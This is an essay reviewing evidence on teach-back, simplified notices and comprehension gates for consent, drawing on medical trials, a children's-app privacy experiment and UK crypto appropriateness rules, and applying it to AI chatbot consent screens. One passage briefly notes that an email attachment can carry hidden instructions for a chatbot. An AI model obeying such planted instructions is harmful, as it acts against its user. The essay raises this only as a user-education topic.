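The newest meta-analysis of teach-back, published by Vick, Pace and colleagues in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* in 2026, covered randomized trials with adult patients and their caregivers. It found no consistent effect on knowledge, according to *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026). Patients did become more confident in managing their health and more likely to follow health advice, but the certainty of the evidence was low to very low.

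Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomized trials with 1,299 participants in children's health care, published between 2008 and 2026. The clearest benefit was that parents measured medicine more accurately. The evidence that parents knew more was of low certainty, and the gains appeared on only some questions. In one trial, parents who had done teach-back were better at stating the dose and how long to give the medicine, but no better at stating what it was for or how to store it.

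Only one of the nine trials came close to isolating the effect of teach-back. It tested whether 85 people caring for children aged one to six could put the right amount of fluoride toothpaste on a brush. Everyone learned the amount from a visual aid, and 43 of them also went through teach-back. The teach-back group's amounts were slightly closer to the ideal, but a gap that size would often arise by chance (P = 0.40). The visual aid may have left little for teach-back to improve.

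*Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion. It reviewed 18 studies, only five of them randomized trials, and listed knowledge among the outcomes that improved most consistently. The review aimed to map how hospitals and clinics use the method, so it reasonably reported the direction of each result without estimating its size. But most studies could report an improvement even if the effect were tiny or created by the study designs.

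The most useful single trial took place in seven US veterans' hospitals that already used a computer program for consent. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) reports on 575 patients about to have elective surgery. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to an extra module that asked them to recount what they had heard. This step, called repeat back, amounts to the first half of the teach-back loop. All the patients then answered questions about their own operation.

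Patients who had repeated the information back averaged 71.4%, against 68.2% for the others. The P value of 0.03 implies a standard deviation of about 18 points and a standardized mean difference of about 0.18. The difference was largest for patients having surgery on the carotid artery in the neck (73.4% against 67.7%), so it averaged less than three points for the rest. The module added 2.6 minutes to each consent conversation. The clinicians accepted the extra time, but it would feel very long to someone opening a chatbot.

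A much smaller trial, *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, took almost the same extra time as the veterans' trial (about two and a half minutes) and seems to have improved understanding three times as much. Volunteers who went through teach-back in a conversation about gallbladder removal scored about one point higher on a 10-point quiz, an SMD of about 0.7 given the standard deviation of 1.43. But the trial had only 34 volunteers, and the 95% range for the gain runs from almost nothing to two points, which includes the veterans' result.

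The large trial is a more reliable forecast, because its patients were facing an operation and its comparison group had a decent explanation. On a six-question check, a gain of 3.2 percentage points is about one extra right answer for every five people.

### Why the reviews disagree

Much of the difference comes from what the comparison group received. One of the trials in children's health care randomly assigned 60 Iranian children with type 1 diabetes and their mothers to teach-back, multimedia education or the hospital's routine education. Afterwards, the children's self-care scores were about 25 points higher with teach-back than with routine education, but only 1.6 points higher than with multimedia, a difference that chance could easily produce. A reviewer could accurately report either result. The trial can show that four sessions of 30 to 45 minutes worked better than routine education,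 but not that teach-back was the reason.

The measured benefit of simplifying a document also depends on the comparison group. In one of the research trials, people read either a simplified booklet or a consent form already simplified to an eighth-grade reading level. Understanding averaged 70% with the booklet and 69% with the form. A company whose notice is already clear should expect a similarly small gain from simplifying it, while one with 20 dense pages of legal text would benefit more.

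Teach-back is also usually combined with other support. A US asthma program that Şenol and colleagues included combined supportive phone calls, lessons in preschools and home sessions that used teach-back. Children whose families took part had better-controlled asthma than those who had only the preschool lessons. The trial can't show which part worked, so anyone who wants to copy the result has to copy the whole program. *The effectiveness of the teach back method on adherence* reviewed a similarly mixed set of 12 studies, which were too varied to average. Four of them found that patients knew more about their disease.

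Weak study designs can produce gains even when nobody has learned anything. Nishimura and colleagues point out that many quiz studies retest only the people who failed the first time. Suppose users have an 80% chance of getting each question right and take a six-question quiz with a pass mark of five. Those who fail will average 61%, partly because they were unlucky. If they then answer six new questions without having learned anything, they will average 80%. The company could advertise a 19-point improvement that was entirely due to chance. A randomized comparison group avoids this problem because chance affects both groups equally.

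Randomization does not help much if researchers then lose touch with many of the participants. In a 2020 trial in a US emergency department, researchers followed up with only 35 of the 66 parents who had received a package including teach-back, compared with 62 of the 83 other parents. Among those reached, 71% of the teach-back group could identify a safe dose of a common children's medicine, compared with 45% of the other group. If every parent they couldn't reach would have answered wrongly, the figures would be 38% and 34%. That assumption is deliberately harsh, and the truth is probably somewhere between. Şenol and colleagues assessed 14 results from their nine trials for such problems and rated none of them at low risk of bias. In the review of consent to procedures, 23 of the 52 trials were at high risk of bias.

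Small trials also exaggerate gains when only the significant results are published. Suppose a new notice really adds five points, and 100 teams each test it with 30 people reading the old version and 30 reading the new one. With a standard deviation of 18, a team needs to see a gap of about nine points for its result to be significant. About 18 teams will, and their average gain will be about 12 points. If only those teams publish, a reviewer who averages their results correctly will still get more than double the real gain.

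Finally, a test can match the teaching too closely. In 1983, Taub and a colleague gave 100 older volunteers a quiz about a study they could join. In one group, anyone who got a question wrong had to take the quiz again, up to three times. That group averaged 89%, against 69% for the other. This is the largest gain from feedback that Nishimura and colleagues report. But people were repeating the same quiz, so it's unclear whether they learned about the study or only the answers. The difference was also no longer significant when the researchers tested retention.

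The trials on surgery have a milder version of this problem. Several gave patients a list of risks and then asked them to recall it. Of the 52 trials, 85% tested whether patients understood the risks, but only 31% tested whether they knew the alternatives to the procedure. A chatbot's builders can guard against the problem as they would with a retake, by saving a new scenario on each fact for the final test.

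### What a rewritten AI notice is likely to gain

Privacy notices are more like AI notices than consent forms are, and the evidence on simplifying them is discouraging. In a survey experiment published in 2016 as *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested notices that followed the usual advice on clearer wording and layout, and notices formatted like a warning label. Neither made much difference to what people understood or to their willingness to share sensitive information.

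Emanuel and colleagues' trial of consent forms is a more hopeful precedent. Their 14-page rewrite raised the average score by nearly 14 points, but their three-page summary raised it by less than four. Shortening a document does not by itself improve understanding, perhaps because a summary leaves out some of what the test covers.

A sensible forecast for a notice that is already fairly clear is an average gain of three to five points. The median gain for rewritten consent forms was three points, and only two in the seven comparisons that involved an actual study. For a long notice in legal language, a gain of 10 to 15 points is possible among people who read it. A forecast above 15 points would need support from a pilot test, because only four of the 21 comparisons in the older research trials showed gains that large.

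These gains apply to people who read the explanation. Participants in these trials knew they were in a study, and many probably expected questions, whereas Marta spent four seconds on the pharmacy's notice. If a quarter of users read a notice, and a rewrite adds 14 points to their scores, the average across all users rises by 3.5 points. Getting more people to read it would help just as much as better wording, since the average would rise by seven points if half of them read the same rewrite.

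Better wording may help chatbot users more than it helped people in the medical trials. In the trials of rewritten forms, the gain was much larger when nobody from the research team was present in either group (an SMD of 2.6, against 0.33 when someone was). Whatever inflated the overall average probably inflated both figures, and the 0.33 comes from only two trials. But a difference in this direction makes sense, because a person in the room can make up for a bad form by answering questions about it. Chatbot users usually read the notice alone, so its wording matters more.

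An average can also hide a useful gain on one fact. Suppose 40% of testers know that a linked source may not support the answer, and a rewritten sentence raises that to 70%. If scores on the other five facts stay the same, the average on a six-question check rises by only five points. The builders would see the gain by checking the separate targets in their test plan. The possibility of such a gain is also a reason to focus the rewrite on the false beliefs they ranked highest instead of polishing the whole notice.

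They also need enough testers to see a gain of the size they expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions, each group needs roughly

*n* = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ gain)²

people. With a standard deviation of 18 points, 26 people per group are enough to detect a gain of 14 points. A gain of five points takes about 210 per group, and a gain of three takes about 580. A team that tests a rewrite on 30 people per version and sees no significant difference has learned that the rewrite was not spectacular, but it may still have been worth making.

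If only 60% of testers know a fact and the target is 80%, a rewritten explanation that helps only as much as most of those in the medical trials will not close the gap. The builders could put the information where the user needs it, such as beside an answer about a dose. Sometimes they can change the product so that users don't need the information. For example, a company that turns training off by default no longer has to teach users that it is on.

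## Checking each user before they consent

Even if a notice meets all its targets, some users will still get a critical fact wrong, and scores from a test sample can't show which users. The chatbot's builders could find out by putting the comprehension check on the consent screen for everyone. They could then explain a fact again to users who got it wrong, before those users type anything private. But every user would have to answer questions, and the company would have to decide what to do about anyone who keeps getting them wrong.

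### A loop for the consent screen

A clinician doing teach-back decides on the spot what to say next, but the builders of a software version have to decide each step in advance.

1. Explain one fact in two or three sentences. Facts about what happens to typed text have to come first, but an explanation of purchases can wait until someone connects a shopping account. Spreading the facts out shortens the first visit but interrupts people later, in the middle of a task.
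2. Ask a question about the fact. Leave the explanation on the screen if the fact is about a setting that people can look up again. Hide it if they will have to remember the fact, such as that an answer can sound certain and be wrong.
3. Show what was wrong. Revealing the right answer teaches quickly but uses up the question. Naming only the topic saves the question, but may leave people with no idea what they misunderstood.
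4. Explain the fact differently. Someone who thinks the company needs permission to train on chats needs a different second explanation from someone who thinks it never trains on them. Six questions with three wrong options each could need 18 of these.
5. Ask again with a new scenario. Each extra round helps some people learn and lets more guessers through, so two rounds is a sensible default.
6. Decide whether to let the person in, change a setting for them, fetch a human or turn them away. Keep their first answers as well as their last.

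Suppose Dev gives his usual answer about Ana's novel, that the company can't train on it because she never gave permission. The next screen explains that the company doesn't need permission first and shows him the training switch in his own account, which is on. Then he gets a question about Ben, who opened an account last week, has never looked at the settings and is about to paste in his CV. If Dev now says that the company may train on the CV, he has applied the fact to a new case.

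### Six designs for one privacy policy

Ma and colleagues tested parts of this loop on 293 US parents of children aged three to eight. The parents had signed up to give feedback on KidsZone, an educational app, and did not know the study was about the consent process. Each parent went through the app's privacy policy of about 1,100 words and took a six-question quiz with a pass mark of 80%, or five right answers.

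The researchers randomly assigned the parents to six designs. One showed plain text, and two showed the same text with key passages highlighted, either with or without short explanations alongside. A fourth followed the plain text with seven illustrated slides that restated the key terms, each shown for at least five seconds. The last two split the policy into sections and required a minimum time on each, again with or without the explanations. In three designs, parents who failed the quiz could review the material and retake the quiz once, and those who failed again could not consent.

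| Design | Passed first time | Passed on the retake | Never passed | Median review time | Found it a burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 8 of 46 (17.4%) | No retake | – | 10 seconds | 17.4% |
| Highlighted | 9 of 47 (19.1%) | No retake | – | 8 seconds | 19.1% |
| Highlighted, with explanations | 10 of 48 (20.8%) | 7 of 38 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 39 seconds | 40.8% |
| Plain text, then slides | 20 of 48 (41.7%) | 6 of 28 | 22 of 48 (46%) | 70 seconds | 31.2% |
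| Paced sections, highlighted | 15 of 49 (30.6%) | No retake | – | 55 seconds | 24.5% |
| Paced sections, with explanations | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 16 of 47 | 31 of 55 (56%) | 51 seconds | 43.6% |

Only 70 of the 293 parents (24%) passed on their first try. The slides did best, but no design reliably beat plain text. Six designs make 15 pairs to compare, and some pairs may differ by chance, so the researchers used a correction that requires stronger evidence for each difference. After the correction, the only reliable difference was between the slides and the paced sections with explanations. Average scores ranged from 52% to 63%, a difference that could also be due to chance.

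The results for the two paced designs are a reason not to read much into the ranking. The designs were nearly the same, but the one with extra explanations had half the pass rate of the other. The explanations may have distracted people, but with about 50 parents per design, the difference may just be noise. Confirming a gap as large as the one between plain text and the paced design with the higher pass rate would take about 160 people in each group.

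The slides are still the most promising idea here. Parents in the slide group saw the key terms twice, the second time in a shorter form with pictures. Ma and colleagues can't say whether the repetition, the pictures or the enforced pace helped, because every parent in that group got all three.

### What the second attempt added

Scores rose on the retake in all three designs that offered one, and 75 of the 113 retakers (66.4%) did better than before. Some of that gain was probably luck, as in older quiz studies that retested only people who had failed. Luck alone should not lift the retakers' average above the whole group's first-attempt average, so comparing the two averages is a rough way to tell luck from learning.

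With highlights and explanations, retakers' scores rose from 42% to 56%, compared with a group average of 54%. With slides, they rose from 42% to 55%, compared with a group average of 60%. Luck could explain nearly all of the gain in both cases. In the paced design with explanations, retakers' scores rose from 46% to 63%, well above the group's 52%, so these parents probably learned something. But they may only have learned what to look for, since the retake used the same six questions.

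This was also the only one of the three designs in which people spent longer on the second review than on the first (a median of 80 seconds, compared with 51). People who could click straight through the highlighted policy spent 8.5 seconds on it the second time.

In every design, people did poorly on a question about how KidsZone resolves disputes. The right answer was that a third party makes a binding decision outside court. On the first attempt 32.4% got it right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and 68.5% of the retakers who had missed it missed it again. The policy says that disputes go to "Rules of Arbitration" and that the arbitrator's decision is final, so rereading it doesn't help someone who doesn't know what arbitration is. This is the best argument in the experiment for explaining a fact differently instead of showing the same text again.

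### Agreement, cost and the people who left

In the three designs without a gate, parents could consent regardless of their quiz score. Of the 32 who had passed, 31 consented (96.9%), as did 107 of the 110 who had failed (97.3%). This means that 107 of the 138 parents who consented (78%) had just failed a quiz on what they were agreeing to. Only four parents declined, too few to tell whether understanding makes people more or less willing to consent. The choice was also hypothetical, since none of the parents was signing up a real child.

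Only asking the parents whether they understood the app's privacy terms would have hidden the problem. Across all six designs, 85.4% said they did, but only 34% had passed the test by the end, even counting retakes.

The extra time for paced sections looks large or small depending on what the builders count. The median parent spent 10 seconds on the plain-text policy, long enough to read about 40 words, and 55 seconds on the paced sections. But the plain-text readers took longer over the quiz, so the median time for the whole first attempt was 122 seconds with plain text and 162 with paced sections. A retake in the paced design with explanations added 143 seconds.

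The retake seems to have annoyed parents more than the pacing did. Between 17% and 25% of parents called the process a burden in the three designs without a retake, compared with 31% to 44% in the three designs with one.

These figures may make the designs look better than they are, because 914 of the 1,207 people who started the study didn't finish it. Most left near the beginning, probably before they had seen much of the consent process. But the burden figures leave out anyone who gave up because of the process, and a parent who wasn't being paid would have had less reason to stay. The quiz also came straight after the policy, so it didn't measure what people remembered a week later.

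### How many people a gate would shut out

After both attempts, 26 of 48 parents had passed with the slides, 24 of 55 with the paced sections and explanations, and 17 of 48 with the highlighted text and explanations. Requiring a pass before consent would have excluded 46%, 56% and 65% of these parents respectively, or 84 of 151 overall. Parents who failed the first attempt were most likely to pass the second with the paced design, but its overall pass rate was still lower than that of the slides because so few people passed the first time. With groups this small, the plausible range for the slides is 33% to 60% excluded, so even the best of the three designs might exclude more than half.

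A company that depends on sign-ups probably wouldn't keep a gate like that for long, and it isn't clear that it should. Several of the questions cover facts that aren't critical. One was about the age below which US law requires a parent's consent, and only 42% of parents knew that it is 13. The parent of a five-year-old would do the same thing if the limit were 10. Another required an example of a "persistent identifier", which is mostly a vocabulary question. Parents might need to know how to get their child's data deleted, and 78.2% did. A gate with only that question would have stopped about a fifth of them on the first attempt, before any second explanation.

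A gate also stops some groups more than others. On the first attempt, 11.8% of parents with a high school education or less passed, compared with 32.1% of those with a graduate degree. The study was too small to support firm conclusions about these groups, but consent researchers have found a difference in the same direction using open-ended questions, and a quiz about legal terms would probably produce one too.

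### The tests that crypto firms must give

The UK already requires a check like this in one industry. Before processing a customer's order, a firm that promotes cryptoassets such as bitcoin to the public must assess whether the customer has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, calls this an appropriateness assessment. It is usually a multiple-choice test.

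The FCA rules are almost the reverse of teach-back. A customer must pass a test before buying, and nobody may help them during it. If they fail, the firm may name the broad area of weakness but not the answers that were wrong, and the next test must use different questions. After a second failure, the customer must wait at least 24 hours before trying again, and the firm may mention that option but not encourage it.

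The FCA's standard is meant to stop people from changing their answers until they pass without understanding any more. That makes sense for a test that determines whether someone can consent, but it is a bad way to teach. A consent screen needs to teach and test, so its builders should separate the two. In the teaching rounds, users see why each wrong answer was wrong and get a new explanation. They then answer one new question without help, and that answer determines whether they can consent. By the FCA's standard, the parents who passed Ma and colleagues' retake would not have counted, because they had already seen the questions.

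The topics come from the FCA's *COBS 10 Annex 4 Assessing appropriateness* (2023), which lists 12. They include the risks that customers can lose all the money they invest and may not be able to sell quickly, and the guidance that they should not generally put more than 10% of their net assets into such products. The list is twice as long as the chatbot's check, and new customers also have to wait out a 24-hour cooling-off period. People can reasonably put up with that before making a risky investment, but few would before asking a chatbot for a recipe.

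### Coaching and repeat attempts

The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) describes how firms applied these rules. Officials visited a sample of crypto firms and found many tests that customers could pass without knowing much. Some tests had implausible wrong options. In others, "all of the above" was correct every time it appeared, or the right answer was always much the longest. Some firms gave customers points for saying they knew a lot. Others wrote questions that contained the information they were supposed to test, and defended gaps in their tests by pointing to a "learn" section elsewhere on the website.

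Most firms set a pass mark that customers could reach while misunderstanding a key risk, though the better firms required correct answers to certain "key" questions. Drawing questions at random from a single bank caused a similar problem, because a test could include several questions about one topic and none about a more important one. The FCA prefers that firms sort the bank by topic and draw one question from each.

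The clearest coaching happened at a nearby step, where customers declare what kind of investor they are. Ordinary customers have to state that they will keep high-risk investments within 10% of their net assets. At some firms, customers who entered a figure outside the permitted range saw a message encouraging them to change it. The software did not record the original figure or whether they changed it. A consent screen that nudges users towards the passing answer and saves only the final one would produce a similarly error-free but worthless record.

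The firms handled repeat attempts better. All the firms reviewed made customers wait at least 24 hours after two failures in a row, and most imposed longer waits after further failures. Some eventually locked people out for good, while others let them try indefinitely, which the FCA regards as poor practice. Few firms told customers about the longer waits before their first attempt.

According to the FCA's *Crypto Regime* (2026), some firms let customers trade even after they had failed the assessment. The regulator has responded by turning the list of 12 topics from guidance into a rule. Of the 24 organizations that commented on the proposals, 17% objected that a compulsory test would become a tick-box exercise without improving anyone's understanding. The FCA answered that it had never intended the test to be one, but this doesn't meet the objection, because its own officials had found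 firms treating it that way. The new rule specifies which topics firms must cover, but it doesn't stop them from always making the right answer the longest, and the advice to offer at least three plausible options is still guidance.

The 2024 review gives no pass rates and doesn't follow customers afterwards, so it can't show whether the tests protect anyone. But it is good evidence of what happens to a test when the company running it earns money only from people who pass. One case suggests that customers can do little about a weak test afterwards. In Walker Morris' *Day v Forex Capital Markets*, a customer who had lost money betting that oil prices would rise argued that the firm had wrongly assessed its service as appropriate for them, and the court dismissed the whole claim.

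An AI company would be under the same pressure, particularly if its first version of the gate turned away half of its new users. The easiest way to raise the pass rate is to make the wrong options more obviously wrong, and nobody outside the company would notice. The people who are responsible for sign-up numbers should therefore not write the questions, and the software should keep every first answer. The builders could also interview people who passed every month. If the pass rate rises but their explanations of the facts don't improve, somebody has made the quiz easier. First answers can also help the company improve the notice. One crypto firm used its sign-up data to find and fix misleading wording, although most firms could not say what they would do with theirs.

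### What to do with people who never pass

Some users will still be wrong after the second explanation. The company can then get a person to help them, set the product so that the misunderstanding does less harm (a protective default), let them use only part of it, or refuse them access. The best option depends on which fact they misunderstood, so a single rule for everyone who scores below five out of six will usually be wrong.

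For facts about data, the default should protect the user, because consent requires understanding. If Dev doesn't understand that the company may train on his chats, he hasn't agreed to it in any useful sense. The company can leave his chats out of training and still let him use the chatbot. If he later wants to allow training, he can answer the question then. The company loses some training data this way, so it will probably prefer one of the other options.

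The six facts from the chatbot's check differ in how much a default can do:

| Fact the user still gets wrong | What the company can do instead | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains on chats unless the user switches this off | Switch it off for this user | Almost nothing |
| Copies and saved memories can outlast a deleted chat | Turn memory off and keep chats for the shortest time possible | Copies kept for legal or security reasons |
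| Staff or contractors may read chats | Leave this user's chats out of routine review | Reviews of suspected abuse |
| Courts and police can obtain chats | Very little, beyond keeping less | Most of the risk |
| A linked source may not support the answer | Show the relevant passage beside the link | The passage itself may be wrong or out of date |
| An answer can sound certain and be wrong | Hand questions about medicine doses to a professional | Errors on every other subject |

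Limited use suits the facts further down the table, and the crypto rules offer a model for it. One firm in the FCA's review had two tests, each for one type of asset, so a customer who passed only one could buy only that type. A chatbot could restrict its riskier features in the same way. Someone who doesn't know that a stranger's attachment can contain hidden instructions could still ask questions, but couldn't connect an email account until they had passed a question about this. People would answer fewer questions, and they would answer each one when it mattered to them. The risk is that the company labels the safe version "basic" and uses the test to sell the version with the riskier features.

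Human help is the closest to real teach-back and the only option on the list that might reveal why someone is stuck, but it is expensive. If 1,000 people a day signed up and failed as often as the parents in the gated designs, 556 of them would need a conversation. At three minutes each, that would take about 28 hours of staff time a day. If the company sent only the people who twice missed the fact about confident wrong answers, and they were 5% of the total, it would need two and a half hours. A pharmacy, which already has pharmacists on the phone, can afford that. A free chatbot with millions of users would struggle to help even that 5%.

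Refusing users who fail the test is the hardest response to justify. UK regulators accept it for crypto, where refused customers lose only the chance to own some, and even in finance they use it sparingly. For products sold without advice, the general FCA rule requires firms to warn customers when a product looks inappropriate. Buyers of stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady price) won't have to take the test if the issuer is in the UK, because the regulator considers those tokens less risky. The FCA's *Quarterly Consultation Paper No. 53* (2026) proposes to exempt buyers of fractions of ordinary shares too, on the ground that these obstacles are for high-risk investments.

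By that reasoning, an AI company should refuse people only if a misunderstanding could cause serious harm, no setting can contain it, and the person has somewhere else to go. Marta's pharmacy could meet all three conditions. If, after two explanations, she still believed the assistant would tell her when it didn't know something, the pharmacy could refuse to let her ask it about doses and connect her to a pharmacist instead, which would serve her father better. If the pharmacy had closed its phone line, refusing her would leave her searching the web, so the pharmacy would do better to let her use the assistant with dose questions blocked.

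Before refusing a user who fails the quiz, the company should also read the question aloud and accept a spoken answer, in case the quiz's written format caused the failure. A relative could sit with the user too, as long as the user gives the answer.

Existing users need separate treatment. A third of those who commented on the FCA's proposals asked how the new test would apply to current customers, including whether firms would have to sell the holdings of anyone who failed. The FCA promised more work on the question. The regime starts on 25 October 2027, and Linklaters' *UK FCA proposes new transitional provisions for selected crypto rules* doesn't list the test among the delays proposed so far. A chatbot company faces a smaller version of this problem when it adds a check for existing users. Those who fail should keep their old conversations and the features they already had, on protective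 settings, and the company should withhold only the new feature.

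## Having a chatbot run the teach-back

Teach-back needs someone to listen to the answer, and a free chatbot has no staff available to do that. *Emotional and Literacy Adaptation in Large Language Model–Based Medical Guidance* puts the number of people who seek health information from ChatGPT at over 40 million a day. Talking with each of one day's users for three minutes would take two million hours, a year's work for about 1,100 people.

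A language model could read what all those people type, but chatbots don't check understanding unless somebody designs them to. In *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* (2025), Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues asked four chatbots for everything a patient would need to know before consenting to each of six cancer operations. Only one of the 24 answers made any attempt to gauge understanding, by offering to explain what the patient's pathology meant.

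### From the question to the record

Suppose Marta's pharmacy builds a teach-back to check whether users know that an answer can sound certain and be wrong. After a short explanation, the assistant asks, "Your neighbor asks this assistant how much ibuprofen he can take, and the answer comes with no warning. What would you tell him?" Marta has to state the fact herself, by typing or speaking, and because the question is about a neighbor, she can answer without mentioning anyone's health.

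The builders have already written a marking guide, using answers from people who tried out the notice:

| Kind of answer | Example | Label | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the fact and names a check outside the assistant | "It sounds sure even when it's wrong, so ring the pharmacist" | Understood | Moves on |
| True, but too general to show what the person would do | "Be careful, AI can make mistakes" | Vague | Asks how he would know if this answer was a mistake |
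| Contradicts the fact | "If there's no warning, it's fine" | False belief | Shows the correction for that belief |
| Doesn't address the question | "What should I write?" | No answer | Explains again, then asks a new question |

A language model can draft such a guide, but people have to check it against the approved text. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions from the consent forms for cancer trials. The questions agreed with human annotations more than 85% of the time, and the model made mistakes when it went beyond the forms.

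A separate copy of the model that takes no part in the conversation should mark the answer. It receives only the fact, the guide and the answer, and returns a label with the words in the answer that support it. If it can't quote any supporting words, the label can't be "understood".

Marta says her neighbor should be careful because AI can make mistakes, so the marker returns "vague". The assistant asks how he would know if this answer was a mistake. She replies that the AI would have told him if it wasn't sure. The marker returns "false belief", and the assistant shows her a pharmacist-approved correction. It then asks about a new case, in which a cousin wants to take two cold remedies together and the assistant has told her this is safe. If Marta gets that wrong too, the pharmacy blocks dose questions on her account and offers to connect her with a pharmacist.

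The pharmacy's record contains the fact, the date, the label for each answer, and the versions of the notice, guide and model.

The builders should also check how the assistant conducts the conversation. *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026) includes criteria for this. Its teach-back criteria closely match the steps clinicians follow, and under another, a topic counts as covered only if the model explained or checked it, rather than just mentioning it.

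### What a correction has to contain

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the correction step. It studied how people read charts that explain an AI system's score for someone applying for a higher credit card limit. One chart showed how much each detail about the applicant had raised or lowered the score, and another showed how the score would change if one detail changed.

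In interviews, nine people mostly understood what each chart showed, but they also drew conclusions from it that it couldn't support. For example, all nine used the second chart to judge which detail had mattered most, often by picking the steepest curve. Giving them the chart that did show this didn't reliably help, and some treated it as confirmation of what they already believed.

The researchers then built a chatbot that compares a user's question with what the chart on the screen can answer. If the chart can't answer it, the chatbot explains why and shows a chart that can. In an online experiment with 316 people, some had only the chart, some had a version of the chatbot that stopped after the explanation, and some had the full version. The chatbot was unavailable during the test, which included questions the chart couldn't answer.

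| Share of unanswerable questions that people recognized | Chart only | Chatbot explains the limit | Chatbot explains the limit and shows the right chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of what raised or lowered the score | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Chart of how the score would change | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People with the full version also did better on the answerable questions (80.4% against 67.6% for the first chart), so learning to choose "cannot tell" more often can't explain all of their improvement. But they spent about six minutes longer on the study and had to ask the chatbot at least ten questions, which few people would do before using an ordinary product.

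At the pharmacy, then, a correction should name the false belief, say why it is false, and replace it with something usable: "You said the assistant would tell your neighbor if it wasn't sure. It can't always tell when it's wrong, so a missing warning doesn't mean the answer is right. A pharmacist can check the dose." The chatbot in the experiment found misreadings in the questions people asked and never invited them to explain anything, so the experiment didn't test teach-back itself. Such a chatbot would miss any misunderstanding in someone like Marta, who thinks she has understood and asks nothing.

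### How consent chatbots have done in trials

The oldest trial, *Using Computer Agents to Explain Medical Documents to Patients* (Bickmore, Pfeifer and Paasche-Orlow, 2009), tested an animated character that talked people through a consent form while pointing at it. People who used the character scored 42%, those who had a person explain the form scored 39%, and the 11 who read it alone scored 26%. The difference between the first two groups was not significant. Reviews often report only those two scores, and Nishimura and colleagues list the 39% as the control group's, which makes the character look useless if readers don't know that the control group had a person explaining the form.

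The character tied with an experienced human explainer, but the groups had only nine people each, so the tie is weak evidence that the two work equally well. The scores were also poor for a test in which everyone could look at the form. The 13 participants with limited health literacy averaged 27% and did no better with the character than with the other methods. One possible reason is that the character used exactly the same words when they asked it to repeat something, whereas a language model can rephrase. The character did have an advantage that teach-back needs, which is that people may be less embarrassed to ask it to repeat things. One participant explained that she would ask a person to repeat something only once, "Because I wouldn't want to seem stupid."

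Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Inform the uninformed*, randomly assigned 238 people to read a consent form online or go through the same text with a chatbot called Rumi. Rumi answered about 86% of people's questions but never checked whether they had understood. The Rumi group scored 61% on comprehension and the form group scored 46%. Sessions with Rumi took 7.75 minutes on average, compared with 1.24 minutes for the form, so the extra time may explain much of the gain. Few people in either group read closely. The researchers had hidden two odd phrases in the text, each mentioning a color (one was about a video with an orange cat), and only 26 of the 238 people correctly picked out both colors afterwards.

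*Using a chat-based informed consent tool in large-scale genomic research* (Savage, LoTempio and colleagues, 2023) describes a scripted chatbot that checked people's understanding of a study of rare genetic diseases with ten multiple-choice questions at the end of the chat. If someone got one wrong, the software explained the right answer and asked the question again at the end. After a second mistake, it emailed the research team to contact the person. Of 59 people, 76% passed the first time and 20% the second, and staff had to follow up with two.

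This is the closest of the three to an automated teach-back, and it shows that software can reduce the conversations staff need to have to only a few. It is weak evidence of understanding, because the retake used the same questions and people could guess the answers to several of them, such as whether the study was voluntary. The question people missed most often was whether they would benefit from taking part (7 of 59). Families also chose between the chat and a conversation with staff, and only those who chose the chat were given the quiz.

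Trials with language models have mostly had them explain and answer questions. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) found 33 studies up to early 2025, but only five had AI take part in getting consent. The studies measured understanding in different ways. Patients about to have a heart scan who could ask GPT-3 questions understood the scan's risks better than those who had only the doctor's explanation. In a vasectomy trial, the higher score for understanding (8.8 against 6.7) was based on clinicians' impressions. A simulated consultation with GPT-4 measured perceived understanding, and 71% of participants felt sufficiently informed.

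Later results point the same way. In a trial with 43 patients starting a weekly weight-loss injection, *“Digital Clinicians” Performing Obesity Medication Self-Injection Education* reports a median knowledge score of 10 for patients taught by an AI avatar and 8 for those taught by nurses. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) reports that people understood data collection, sharing and retention better when a language model explained a service's policy, and took about as long. These are good reasons to let a chatbot explain, but they don't establish whether it can judge a user's explanation.

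### How far to trust the marker

Current models are much stronger than those in most of these trials, and a sentence or two about one fact is easy to read. Deciding whether to accept an answer like "be careful with it" is harder, and depends mainly on the marking guide. Builders can therefore learn little about their own marker from how accurately models mark school essays, or even another product's quiz.

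Some indirect evidence comes from education. *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* (2026) describes a model that questions students as they build physics simulations and judges whether their replies show understanding. Students who had got further with the task passed more often, with a correlation of 0.40. So the judgments weren't random, but the correlation doesn't show how many were wrong.

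The builders can measure the model's marking errors themselves. Two people mark 200 testers' answers without seeing the model's labels, settle their disagreements, and count how often the model passes people who understand and people who don't. Suppose those rates are 90% and 15%, and 600 of 1,000 users understand the fact. The model passes 540 of the 600 and 60 of the other 400. That makes 600 passes, the same as the number who understand, but one in ten of the people who pass don't understand. The totals match because the model also wrongly fails 60 people who do.

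The same marker does much worse after a bad explanation. If only 200 of the 1,000 users understand, it passes 180 of them and 120 of the others, so 40% of those who pass do not understand. If 900 understand, that share is under 2%. Improving the explanation so that 800 understand instead of 600 cuts the share from 10% to 4%. This is a slightly larger drop than we would get by halving the 15% rate at which the marker passes people who do not understand.

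A second round lets more errors through. Of the 400 people who failed the first round, 60 understood and 340 didn't. If nobody learns from the correction, the marker passes 54 of the 60 and 51 of the 340. In total, 705 people have then passed, and 111 of them (16%) do not understand. In practice some people will learn, which improves the figures.

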